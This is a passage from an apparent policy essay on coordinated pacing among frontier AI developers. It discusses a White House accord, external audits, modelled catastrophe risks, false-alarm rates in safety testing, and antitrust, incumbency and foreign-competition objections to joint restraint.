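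Anthropic also removed much of the report before publication. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. A pacing agreement may not require those details, since rivals mainly need to know a company's speed rather than its methods. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also said that this investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators the company had promised. The investigation therefore does not show whether Anthropic has kept that promise.

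Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI released figures on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed using the measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A shared measure would make companies easier to compare, but this one would miss progress from later stages of training. Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures.

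### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

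The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord therefore does not change the payoffs in the two-developer game. But it could improve a developer's estimate of the danger, since an external audit may provide the independent second test that makes waiting worthwhile. The companies do not have to publish the results, so rivals may not learn what an audit finds.

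Gan uses his model to estimate the most that such audits might achieve by increasing safety work. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%. If the labs did the same safety work under a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4.1%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, so an audit that caught a serious fault could do more good than this calculation suggests.

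By early December, officials had met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a step towards putting the third layer into practice. If the auditors adopted a common standard, they could also provide the certificates that Tan's collateral scheme needs. Companies that could choose their own auditors and tests might pick those most likely to approve their models.

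Amodei had asked for a stronger version in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his call for mandatory third-party testing for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw models that failed. Such a law could make a warned developer hold back a model without help from its rivals. But it would not limit how fast companies developed their next models. The agency and the company might also interpret the same evidence differently, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed.

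### Objections to joint restraint

#### Most first warnings are false alarms

A rule that made everyone stop whenever one company found a problem would stop a great many safe systems. If five developers test similar safe systems independently, each with a 20% chance of a false flag, there is a 67% chance that at least one test raises a flag. Requiring more flags helps considerably:

| Flags needed for everyone to stop | Chance of stopping safe systems | Chance of stopping dangerous systems |
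|---|---|---|
| One of five | 67% | Almost 100% |
| Two of five | 26% | 99% |
| Three of five | 6% | 94% |

As with voting, this works only if the tests are independent.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about regulation in general. In its model of a short race, ignoring safety makes development faster but risks a setback that costs the developer its winnings. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps only when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below that range, developers do better on average by taking the risk, and above it they come to choose safety without regulation. These percentages are high partly because the model limits an unsafe developer's losses to its winnings. If a failure did much more damage, regulation would be worthwhile at far lower risks.

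Restraint can also be temporary. Suppose the two developers in the running example agree to hold after the flag until an independent second test, and are then free to decide whether to deploy. Each has an expected payoff of −0.12, compared with −2.69 if both deploy straight away. Waiting for the test therefore provides most of the benefit of joint holding without requiring them to abandon their systems permanently.

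Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a graduated response modelled on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Companies would score each model they use internally on its computing power, autonomy and reach, how consistently it behaves under pressure, and how much expert testing it has had. Riskier models would automatically get stronger isolation, slower deployment and more audits. An hour of testing through a model's public interface alone would count for a fifth as much as an hour with full access, though Mehta treats such weights as placeholders. No US agency yet has the power to enforce the system. A false alarm would do less harm under this scheme than under an outright ban, but small increases in safeguards might be too weak to stop a race between companies.

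#### Antitrust law

When competitors agree to keep their products off the market, customers have less choice and the companies may be able to charge more for what they already sell. The writer in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause raises this antitrust problem most acutely. Even the accord may raise antitrust problems, and Gan cites Crowell & Moring's concern about its signatories meeting regularly to set standards.

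One response proposed in Lawfare is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason". They would then weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, whereas some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal whatever their benefits. Gan similarly suggests treating standards for pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output.

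This reply is more convincing for shared testing than for a joint pause, which restricts what customers can buy. Companies could make a pause easier to defend by linking it to a specific danger and an end date, and by leaving prices and existing products out of the agreement. If the government imposed the same limit on every company, they would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with each other.

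#### Protecting incumbents

Joint restraint may suit companies that already have successful products, because they can keep selling them while the rules delay newcomers. Smaller developers have also complained of being left out after the White House discussed rules for frontier models in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

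Supporters of regulation reply that it can exempt small companies. Amodei cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, where some provisions apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. But startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the extra work, according to a Lawfare article on his proposals.

A revenue threshold can also exempt the wrong companies, since a small company with a very capable model can undo everyone else's restraint. A threshold based on capability or computing power would match the danger more closely and still exempt most startups. Publishing the rules and the reasons for them would make it easier to see whether the rules protected the public or the companies that helped write them.

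#### Foreign rivals

If American companies slow down, foreign competitors may catch up. The usual reply is that the American lead leaves time for some restraint. Amodei puts Chinese developers six to 12 months behind. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. On those figures, American companies could use their lead to substantially reduce the risk.

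That would use up the largest lead in Amodei's range, and the 47% excludes any danger from the foreign developers themselves, who might by then have caught up and take fewer precautions. American companies also could not use the same lead again after the next warning. Export controls on advanced chips might widen the lead, which is one reason a developer that favours pacing may also support them. The controls would not reassure Chinese developers that American ones would hold back, so a pause longer than the lead would need an agreement covering both countries.
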